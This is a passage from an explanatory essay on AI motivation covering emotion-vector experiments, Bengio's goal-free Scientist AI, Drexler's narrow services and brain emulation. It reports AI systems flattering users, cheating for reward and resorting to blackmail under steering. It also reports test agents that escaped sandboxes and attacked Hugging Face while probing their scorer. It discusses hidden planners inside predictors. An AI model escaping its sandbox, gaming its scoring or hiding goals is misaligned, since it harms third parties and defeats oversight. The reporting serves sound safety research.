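The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower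 (−0.74).

To test whether the vectors influence the preferences or merely accompany them, the researchers took half the activities and added an emotion vector while the model read about them. Adding "blissful" raised the activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 emotions they tested, vectors that correlated with a preference in the first test also tended to cause one when added.

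The vectors also influenced how often the model flattered users, cheated to get a reward or resorted to blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as "functional emotions", meaning that the model behaves as a person with an emotion would, and that an internal pattern for that emotion helps cause the behaviour. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

This is much better evidence than a questionnaire, because the researchers altered something inside the model and its choices changed as a result. But it comes from one model, and from the company that sells it. The result is also compatible with role-playing. The vectors came from stories about invented people, and the model uses them for whichever character matters at that point in the text, whether the user, someone in a story or the assistant.

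The emotions also work differently from an animal's needs, such as hunger, which grows until the animal eats. The researchers found no activity that continuously maintains the assistant's mood, although the model can recover the mood by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation. They expect the model to have learned concepts of hunger and tiredness too, but these come up far less often in its work as an assistant than enthusiasm or concern.

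Language models complicate the idea of leaving out human drives. Hawkins expected that designers would have to make a deliberate effort to give a machine motivations. Nobody built hunger or affection into language models, but they have learned versions of some human motives from human writing. These motives affect what the models do, and developers have to make a deliberate effort to control them.

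### Agents that wanted to know how OpenAI was marking them

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their skill at attacking computer systems. OpenAI had meant to keep them in sandboxes, isolated environments without internet access, but they got out and worked together. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent people to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside source on the agents' motives. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

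The agents' behavior doesn't sound like a struggle for survival or power. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reports that some ended their own runs to produce information the others could use, and that a minority refused to join the attack and called it unethical. The theorems on power-seeking might instead lead one to expect agents that keep their options open.

LeCun thinks the incident shows nothing worrying about machine motives. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked them to, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". Social Europe similarly describes the agents as obedient tools serving a goal people had assigned. But OpenAI says their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

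LeCun is right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack and that no human-like urge is needed to explain it. His claim that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" is harder to defend. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, and they acted as if a scorer might read their reasoning and mark them down. Social Europe reports that no such scorer existed and that their answers would have received full marks anyway. They therefore attacked another company for something that neither their instructions nor their actual scores required. Like the agent that learned to collect keys, they seem to have acquired a goal close to, but different from, the one in training.

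The worry resembles that of people sitting exams, and it has two obvious possible sources. Human writing is full of students and employees who worry about how others will judge them. Training that rewards high scores could also produce a concern with scoring in any system, even without human examples to copy. According to Social Europe, earlier training had reinforced the hacking and the cooperation, which favours the second explanation for at least some of the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR suggests removing parts of the training data and seeing what changes, which would directly test how much these motives come from people.

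### A workspace that nobody designed

In work published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues mainly aimed to find out whether language models have a global workspace, which many neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processes run separately and unconsciously, but at any moment a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can access. A person can then talk about that information, reason with it or use it for an unfamiliar task.

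The researchers first measured how much a given pattern of internal activity raises the chance that the model will produce each token in its vocabulary, now or later, averaged across 1,000 texts. They call the resulting set of patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of such effects. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

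In one experiment, Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, swaps like this changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the matching new one 70% of the time.

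Other tasks don't go through the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for the country's currency before the euro, the model answered with the franc instead of the peseta, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Global workspace theory predicts this division, because routine skills shouldn't need the workspace. According to Anthropic, Claude still chatted normally when the J-space was suppressed altogether, but it lost its more demanding kinds of reasoning.

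Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and colleagues, who include two of the scientists who developed the theory. Those two consider the finding a landmark but list several differences. The brain's workspace depends on circulating signals, while the J-space operates within a single pass through the layers. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and either fully or not at all, and the evidence for this in Claude is still incomplete. The J-space can hold about 25 words at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although many of the words overlap and seem to amount to about six ideas.

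Researchers at Eleos AI Research, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are less sure that the J-space counts as a global workspace and very uncertain whether language models have any experiences. The finding matters for brain-inspired design either way. Engineers did not copy this feature from the brain, but the network developed it during training because it helped with the task, and it may be important for flexible thought.

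The finding is much weaker evidence about motivation, since a workspace makes information available but doesn't determine what the system will do with it. But a comparison of models before and after assistant training showed that the workspace was already there in the model that had only learned to predict text. Assistant training added the assistant character's point of view, so that concern for a user began to appear while the model was still reading the user's message. The word "damn" appeared when the trained model failed to suppress a thought as instructed. The machinery for flexible thinking therefore seems to develop before the assistant's particular concerns, which is some evidence that the first can exist without the second. The evidence would be stronger if the first stage of training had used something other than human writing.

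In one small experiment, researchers told Claude that its last choice had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. The J-space then held words for repeating or switching, and when the researchers swapped these words, Claude's decision flipped. The J-space held Claude's plan, but the happiness or sadness came only from the researchers' prompt.

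## Yoshua Bengio's design for an intelligence with no goals

Language models pick up human motives because they learn to write what people would write. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants a machine to learn from human writing without imitating it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a machine, called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. Bengio wants it to have no goals at all, whereas other designs replace human drives with different goals, such as winning at chess.

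### Two theories about a failing solar cell

Scientist AI has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, that could explain the data. The inference machine answers questions by combining the predictions of those theories. The world model resembles the map that Hawkins thinks the neocortex makes, except that it contains many competing theories at once.

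The machine gives more weight to a theory if it fits the data well and takes few words or symbols to state. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting probability. If *T* is a theory and *D* is the data, then:

P(*T* given *D*) is proportional to P(*D* given *T*) × P(*T*)

To find the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*, the machine multiplies each theory's prediction by that theory's weight and adds up the results:

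P(*Y* given *X* and *D*) = sum over all *T* of P(*Y* given *X* and *T*) × P(*T* given *D*)

Suppose an engineer's solar cells fail in damp air, and only two theories could explain it. Either water gets in at the edges, or heat cracks the back sheet and water gets in through the cracks. The crack theory takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of the edge theory's probability. But the cells failed fastest in hot rooms, which the crack theory predicts much better. The engineer asks whether a thicker edge seal would keep a cell working for a year.

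| | Water enters at the edges | Heat cracks the back sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the test results under this theory | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Weight (product divided by 0.20) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the thicker seal works | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The machine's answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. A system that used only the more likely theory would have answered 0.2. Bengio and colleagues say that ordinary training often produces such overconfidence, because a network can score just as well by assigning all the probability to one good explanation. The difference matters most when judging whether an action would hurt somebody, because a plausible theory that predicts harm is a reason for caution even if another theory is more likely.

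A real machine could never list every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average. The researchers favour training methods that sample theories in proportion to their weights instead of searching for the single best one. In 2025 they acknowledged that these methods had worked only on narrow subjects with short theories, and that a network might never find the best theory.

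### Keeping goals out

Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness. Their machine would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by outputting probabilities. By goal-directedness they mean preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning. A program that sorts pictures by following the evidence has no such preference, but it would gain one if its programmers gave one kind of picture double weight.

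Unlike AlphaZero, which learned from wins and losses, Scientist AI would learn from a fixed collection of data, and training would improve only its explanations of that data. Nothing that happened after people read its answers could influence the training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would even forbid engineers to choose between two saved versions of the network by checking which one's forecasts came true after release, because that could favour a version whose forecasts had changed events. Engineers could still record what happened and use it as data for a later machine.

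Before training, software would turn most human writing into records of who said what. For example, a claim on the Flat Earth Society's website would become a record that the society made the claim in 2025. The machine would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true, as part of explaining why somebody made it. Thousands of people have written that Montreal is cold in January, and the simplest explanation is that the claim is true.

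This treatment should also keep human motives out of the system. A language model trained on a prisoner's letter begging for his life learns to produce similar pleas. Scientist AI would treat the letter as evidence that the prisoner wanted to live. Because language models learn to imitate such pleas, the full version would not start from an existing one.

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the software that prepares the data, but they don't supply a finished method. They also assume that the machine will learn what "this claim is true" means from material that mostly records what people said. It might instead learn something like "well-informed people would say this", which would give the same answer to most questions. They expect a wrong meaning to fit the full range of data less well than the right one, and they want experiments to test that assumption.

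The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical definition of having no stake in the future, called consequence invariance. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them everywhere in the questions should not change the machine's answers.

In one example, a counter moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers, and the machine's published forecast affects which way it goes. Let *b*(*z*) be the forecast chance of a step to the right from position *z*, minus ½. Swapping left and right leads to the condition:

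*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

A machine steering the counter to 5 would have to favour a step to the right from both 3 and −3, so *b*(3) and *b*(−3) would both be positive, which the condition rules out. The condition doesn't rule out steering the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues have not worked out. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained network will make asymmetric mistakes.

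### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal-based non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the design. It had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio said the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. By January 2026 he was convinced that machines without hidden goals were possible. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that his confidence came from a new line of work rather than a single finding.

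Most of LawZero's published work on the design is theory. LawZero lists the 2025 paper, which came out before the launch, and a non-technical overview. It also lists an experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence it had been processing at the time. The models could often answer perfectly. The result is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is in training, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

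The formal safety argument followed in July 2026. Later that month, the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating the core parts of Scientist AI at scale. So far, the design is only a detailed argument that a goal-free general intelligence could exist. LawZero does not seem to have published results from a trained Scientist AI by late 2026, so nobody can yet compare its abilities with those of a language model.

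### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose people ask the machine how likely a bank is to fail this month. If it answers 5%, customers leave their money there, and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it answers 90%, they withdraw their savings, and the chance rises to 90%. Either answer would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the machine gives. Bengio and colleagues add that a machine trained for long-term accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable.

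In 2025 they proposed asking the machine what would happen if nobody saw its answer, for instance because the computer deleted it at once. The machine then has one correct forecast, though it describes a world in which nobody reads the forecast. The method also fails if the imagined situation contradicts the data, because the situation then has zero probability and the formula for the answer becomes zero divided by zero. Any answer then counts as correct, which would give a hidden agent room to choose. The questions therefore have to be consistent with what the machine knows.

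The 2026 paper treats publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the machine must predict. Let *f*(*q*) be the chance that the bank fails after someone publishes the forecast *q*. Separate software looks for a forecast that will still be right once people have read it:

*q* = *f*(*q*)

For the bank, both 5% and 90% satisfy the equation. The software would choose between them using a written rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. If no forecast satisfies the equation, the software would use one that comes close.

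Preferring the 5% forecast is sensible, but it is still a preference about what happens to the bank. The proposal moves that preference into a rule that people can read and change. The predictor may have no goals, but the complete system has at least one, which is to avoid harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the part of the system meant to avoid harm is sensitive to consequences.

### Could a planner develop inside the predictor?

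To predict a chess player's next move, a machine has to work out what the player is planning. The Claude model that chose its rhyme before writing the line also shows that networks trained on prediction can plan ahead. Such a network might start to plan for goals of its own.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues replied that a theory that includes a hidden agenda takes longer to state. Ten extra bits would cut its starting probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Scheming would also use up computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. But a machine that predicts people already needs a planner, and redirecting it might take far fewer bits than adding a new one, which weakens this reply.

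The 2026 argument applies wherever the bad answers come from. It concerns harms that a predictor could cause only through many coordinated errors, and states that:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group of randomly initialised networks with similar training scores. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as a mathematical argument that danger is extremely unlikely under clearly stated conditions.

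The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues illustrate *R* with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. It must wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause the harm they have in mind. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

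Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration does, and a neural network's errors often share a cause. A single error, such as treating flattery as always harmless, might lead a predictor to approve all 10,000 replies. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. Bengio and colleagues also admit that a network may contain information that never appears in its written explanations, so inspectors could miss a hidden planner.

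### Turning the predictor into an agent

A user could ask Scientist AI what someone who wanted a better solar cell would do next, take that step, and include the result in the next question. Software could repeat this thousands of times a day. The user would then have a machine that runs projects and has reasons to stay switched on. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could do this deliberately or by accident.

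Their main defence is a guardrail, in which the predictor estimates whether releasing an answer would cause harm. In the 2026 version, the system compares the probability of harm if it releases the answer, *p*₁, with the probability if it gives no answer, *p*₀:

increase in risk = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

If an answer would raise the probability from 1% to 2%, the increase is about 0.70, so a system with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer. However, many answers that each pass the test could be dangerous together, and the 2026 safety argument assumes that they aren't.

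An owner who wanted an unrestricted agent could also remove the guardrail, so Bengio and colleagues call for laws and international treaties as well. They want to use the predictor to supervise agents that other people build, too. Bengio says the predictor would have to be at least as smart as the agent it supervises, so even this use depends on making a goal-free predictor very capable. The possibility of misuse suggests that many copies of such a predictor wouldn't stay goal-free for long, though it doesn't show that one can't exist.

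### Would an agent be smarter?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to a person. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools. Agents can act without waiting for a person to approve each step, which makes them more useful to a business. They would also be more intelligent, because learning and thinking involve many choices, such as which example to study, which experiment to run and when to stop. A system that learns to make these choices well should outperform one that learns from whatever data it is given.

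Suppose a solar cell's coating fails above some temperature, which could be any of 1,000 values. An experimenter who chooses each test can halve the range every time and find the temperature in ten tests, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Someone who receives results for randomly picked temperatures would typically need many hundreds of tests.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a machine can choose experiments without wanting anything from the world. It can use its probabilities to calculate which test should most reduce its uncertainty, then recommend that test to a person. Halving the range is a simple rule of this kind, and Monty chooses where to move its sensor in a similar way. Scientist AI would also choose some of its own computations. During training it could concentrate on cases it predicts badly, and when answering a question it could look for the explanations that help most.

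This deals with much of Gwern's argument about experiments. His argument about thinking is harder to answer, because a system may have to learn from its successes how best to choose a line of thought, as Byrnes also argues. Scientist AI would learn which explanations to consider, and its training would favour choices that improve its predictions. Someone could reasonably call that a reward, but it would depend only on calculations inside the computer, so it would give the machine no direct incentive to influence what people did with the answer.

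Bengio and colleagues use the game of Go to argue that their design would be efficient. The rules of Go fit on one page, but playing well takes a large network, which can practise on as many games as the rules can generate. They expect a machine with a good world model to need less real data because it could likewise train on examples the model generates. However, the example also supports Gwern's argument, because AlphaGo became so strong partly by learning from a reward for winning.

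So far, companies have behaved much as Gwern predicted. OpenAI and Google were already investing heavily in agents when LawZero began, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Infobae reports that Bengio acknowledges most leading laboratories prefer agents, and that he attributes this to the prospect of quick profits and lower costs. This preference is weak evidence about the limits of a goal-free machine, since nobody has built one on a comparable scale.

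### General ability from many narrow services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed another alternative to a single powerful agent in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He thought general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task and limited time and resources. One service might translate documents and another might design circuits. When people needed something new, other services would help develop a system for it. Together, the services could learn to do almost anything, although no single one could.

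For the solar-cell project, one service would read the research literature, another would suggest materials, and a third would simulate them. People would choose between the proposals and decide what to do next. Drexler's services could learn from rewards and have goals, while Bengio's predictor must do neither. But the services' goals would be narrow and would end with the job. For example, a service rewarded for producing an accurate translation by noon would gain little from having more money or running for longer.

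Coordination is the difficult part, because somebody has to notice when the simulations disagree with the laboratory results and change the plan. A service that did this for months would need broad knowledge and a lasting goal, so it would be hard to tell apart from the project-running machine. Drexler expected people to keep this role, but companies have a reason to automate it, given Gwern's point about speed.

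Language models have also developed differently from what Drexler's picture might suggest, because one network can now translate, write code and discuss chemistry. Companies can still give such a network small tasks with strict limits, so his advice about how to use AI may hold up better than his account of where general ability would come from. Bengio's predictor could be one of Drexler's services, estimating the harm that the other services' plans might do.

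## Copying a whole brain, motivations included

Bengio's predictor would depend on a good theory of reasoning and have no goals. Whole-brain emulation is nearly the opposite, because engineers could copy a brain without knowing why it behaves as it does. In *Whole brain emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that engineers would need only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the rules for how its parts change from moment to moment. They thought that emulation, unlike AI, could be achieved by extending existing technology. Since then, AI has advanced much faster than emulation.

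A faithful copy of a human brain would have the original's drives as well as its general intelligence. A copy of a chemist's brain might keep trying to stop solar cells from failing in damp air, but it would also miss her children, want its colleagues' respect and worry about being switched off.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which also has to reproduce the processes inside the brain that produce them. A language model trained on the chemist's diary might write just as she does. But if somebody asked it about a childhood holiday that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation would remember the holiday if she did, and would otherwise report that it had no memory of it.

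### From a living brain to a running copy

Making an emulation takes six steps:

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain, to learn how the cells behave.
2. After death, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
3. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.
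4. Researchers assign properties to the cells and synapses, such as how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how it changes with experience.
5. A computer calculates how the activity of all the neurons changes from one moment to the next.
6. Engineers connect the simulated brain to a robot or a simulated body, which supplies sensations and carries out movements.

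The last step affects motivation directly, because hormones from the gut and body fat help control hunger. A copied brain would need simulated hormones to get hungry at the right times.

### Why nobody has fully copied a worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. Forty years later, no computer model reproduces everything the worm does.

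OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated the worm's neurons, muscles and body. Researchers had measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's cells, so the project had to estimate many of these properties from other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but it doesn't yet learn or find food by smell. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a major limitation is that signals pass from the simulated neurons to the body but not back. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm, which includes 136 of the worm's neurons, added that feedback, and its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical.

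A wiring diagram shows where neurons meet, but often leaves unclear how strongly one neuron affects another, or even whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these effects directly by using light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and watching how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

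Only 6% of the pairs passed the researchers' strict test for a reliable response. Many neurons wired directly to each other reliably showed no response. The researchers also used the connectome to build a simulation that predicted the responses, taking indirect routes into account. Its predictions agreed poorly with the measurements, even after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of every existing connection to fit the data as well as possible.

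Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate outside their synapses. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many other neurons responded when the researchers activated it. Three types responded strongly, although the wiring predicted no response. In mutant worms that have trouble releasing certain signalling chemicals, these responses were weaker or absent. The chemicals, mostly small proteins called neuropeptides, spread through the fluid around the cells and affect any neuron with the right receptor.

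These results come from immobilised worms whose genetic modifications made them less active than normal. The simulation relied on timing assumptions that could be wrong. Randi and colleagues add that signals which spread by diffusion may be slower or weaker in a larger brain. Even so, their measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than its anatomy did.

The missing chemicals are especially important for copying motivations. A worm on food alternates between roaming, when it travels quickly, and dwelling, when it stays in roughly the same place. Steven Flavell and colleagues reported in 2013 that serotonin prolongs dwelling and a neuropeptide called PDF prolongs roaming. The neuron RID releases a form of PDF. No worm simulation included neuropeptides when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field. A model based on wiring alone might therefore reproduce many of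 the worm's reflexes but miss what makes it roam at one time and dwell at another.

### A virtual fly that never gets full

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to model the whole brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

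Their model treats every neuron as a leaky container. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, which otherwise drifts back to a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The effect of one neuron on another depends on how many synapses connect them:

effect = number of synapses × strength of one synapse × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory)

Suppose each synapse changes the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.25 millivolts, and a feeding neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest. If two sugar-sensing neurons fire, each with 20 synapses onto the feeding neuron, they add 10 millivolts and the feeding neuron fires. If a bitter-sensing neuron with 16 inhibitory synapses onto the feeding neuron also fires, the total drops to 6 millivolts and the feeding neuron does not fire.

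When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons in this simple model, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to those tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted how different tastes interact and which neurons make a fly groom its antennae. The researchers confirmed some of these predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies. Despite the poor results in the worm, the fly's wiring evidently contains a lot of information about these behaviours.

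In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly controlled by this model. The fly walked around a simulated sandpit, stopped to clean off dust and ate a piece of banana. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more modest system. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passed sensory information from the virtual body to the brain model, then used a few of the model's output neurons to control the body's speed and direction. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affected the body. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The company described the activity in the fly's visual system as "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect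 on behaviour.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the body's controllers produced most of the simulated fly's behavior. A real fly uses thousands of neurons in its nerve cord, the insect version of a spinal cord, to turn a command such as "walk forward" into leg movements. Eon simulated none of these neurons. A short program that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk might have produced almost the same video.

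Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem with a "digital sphinx", a simulated worm's nervous system connected to a virtual fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train a network between the two, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga thinks a random network might have controlled Eon's fly as well. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly wasn't a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

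The sphinx shows that realistic walking is poor evidence of a realistic brain. But the referees of *The digital sphinx* noted that Brunton's team didn't test a random network. Real worms move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. The sphinx also doesn't discredit Shiu's original predictions, since his team checked some against living flies.

Eon Systems acknowledges that its model mostly lacks internal states, learning and hormones, and that hunger, arousal and mating change how a real fly responds to the same sensation. A real fly loses interest in sugar after a large meal. The virtual fly can taste sugar and extend its mouthparts, but it has nothing much like hunger to make it stop eating or look for more. So far, engineers have copied some of the circuits that carry out a drive, but not the changing need behind it.

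### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

The next large step is mapping the mouse brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before mapping it, the researchers recorded the activity of many of these neurons while the mouse watched videos. This makes the map unusually useful, because scientists rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same brain.

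| Nervous system | Neurons | Compared with the row above | Largest detailed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | – | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly (brain only) | 139,255 | 460 times as many | Whole brain |
| Mouse (brain only) | About 70 million | 500 times as many | About 0.2% of the brain |
| Human (brain only) | About 86 billion | 1,200 times as many | Less than 0.0001% of the brain |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, images of a mouse brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill about one exabyte, or a million one-terabyte drives. Images of a human brain would need more than 2,000 times as much storage.

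The cost of mapping a connectome is falling quickly. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation, and recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human connectome down to about $86 billion.

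That projection may be too optimistic for mammals, whose neurons are large and have complicated shapes. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a complete mouse connectome. Imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Correcting the software's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Software has improved since then, and Zanichelli and colleagues think correcting a cubic millimetre now costs about as much as imaging it.

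Recording living neurons will be harder to scale up than imaging preserved tissue, because researchers can leave preserved tissue under a microscope for years but have to record a living brain while it works. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or just over 1% of the brain, and miss many individual signals. Nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail, even in the worm. To copy a human brain, researchers would have to infer most of the cells' properties from their shapes and molecules, using rules learned from smaller animals. The worm results suggest that researchers don't yet know those rules well enough.

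Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a mouse brain would need one or two terabytes of memory. A single modern AI chip can do the calculations fast enough but has less than a third of the memory needed.

The most detailed maps of mammalian brains so far are samples of cortex. They contain none of the cells in the hypothalamus that make a mouse hungry or aggressive. If researchers keep starting with the cortex, which is the part Hawkins wants to copy, they may have a good map of it long before they can map the parts that supply the drives.

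### Could engineers copy only the cortex?

The cortex depends on the hypothalamus and brainstem for much more than drives. Cells there release acetylcholine, noradrenaline and other chemicals that keep the cortex awake, and damage to the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma even if the cortex is healthy. The brainstem also helps turn the eyes towards sudden movements, and its dopamine cells send signals that train the rest of the brain.

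An operation for severe epilepsy gives some idea of what a cortex does without these signals. Surgeons disconnect most of one half of a child's cortex from the rest of the brain but leave its blood supply intact. Michele Colombo and colleagues recorded the brain activity of ten such patients in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans* (2025). The disconnected half produced slow waves like those of deep sleep while the patients were awake. It cannot report what it experiences, but a copied cortex in that state would be unlikely to design a solar cell.

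Engineers might replace the missing regions with software that keeps the cortex awake and gives it sensory input. They would still have to decide what should direct its attention and learning. Suppose they copied the chemist's cortex and basal ganglia, left out her hypothalamus and brainstem, and fixed the reward signal at zero. At first the copy might still want to solve the damp problem, because her learned goals depend partly on connections in the copied regions.

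If Byrnes is right about how the brain learns, those goals would fade. Each time the copy thought of a promising experiment, it would predict a reward and receive none. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the earlier café example, a predicted value of 0.6 would fall to 0.54 after one such thought and to about 0.21 after ten. The copy might end up like the patients who sat doing nothing until somebody spoke to them.

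Engineers could prevent this by switching off learning, but then the copy would struggle with any problem that took more than a few minutes of learning to solve. Or they could write a new reward signal, perhaps for improvements in solar cells. The copy would then resemble Byrnes's brain-like machine, but would start with an adult's knowledge and habits. This might be a practical way to get general intelligence with fewer human drives, although many of the chemist's learned motives would come with her knowledge. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved whether engineers can isolate a region such as the cortex.

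### Changing the motives of a copy

It would probably be easier to start with a complete copy and change one drive at a time. Hunger is a good candidate because a computer doesn't need food. Engineers could leave the brain alone and set the simulated hormones to the levels of someone who has just eaten.

Engineers could also silence particular cells in the copy. In 2005, Serge Luquet and colleagues destroyed one type of neuron in the hypothalamus of living mice. Adult mice stopped eating, but mice that lost the same cells soon after birth ate almost normally. So removing cells that support a drive can have a very different effect in an adult brain than in one that is still developing. Engineers would also have to identify the right cells, and most connectomes contain little of the molecular information that distinguishes cell types.

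Sandberg wrote in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) that researchers could change an emulation's settings to imitate a painkiller, or block the output of its pain system completely. He warned that this assumes they know which parts of the brain produce suffering. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that engineers might adjust an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. They could try each change on a copy and go back to the saved original if the result was bad.

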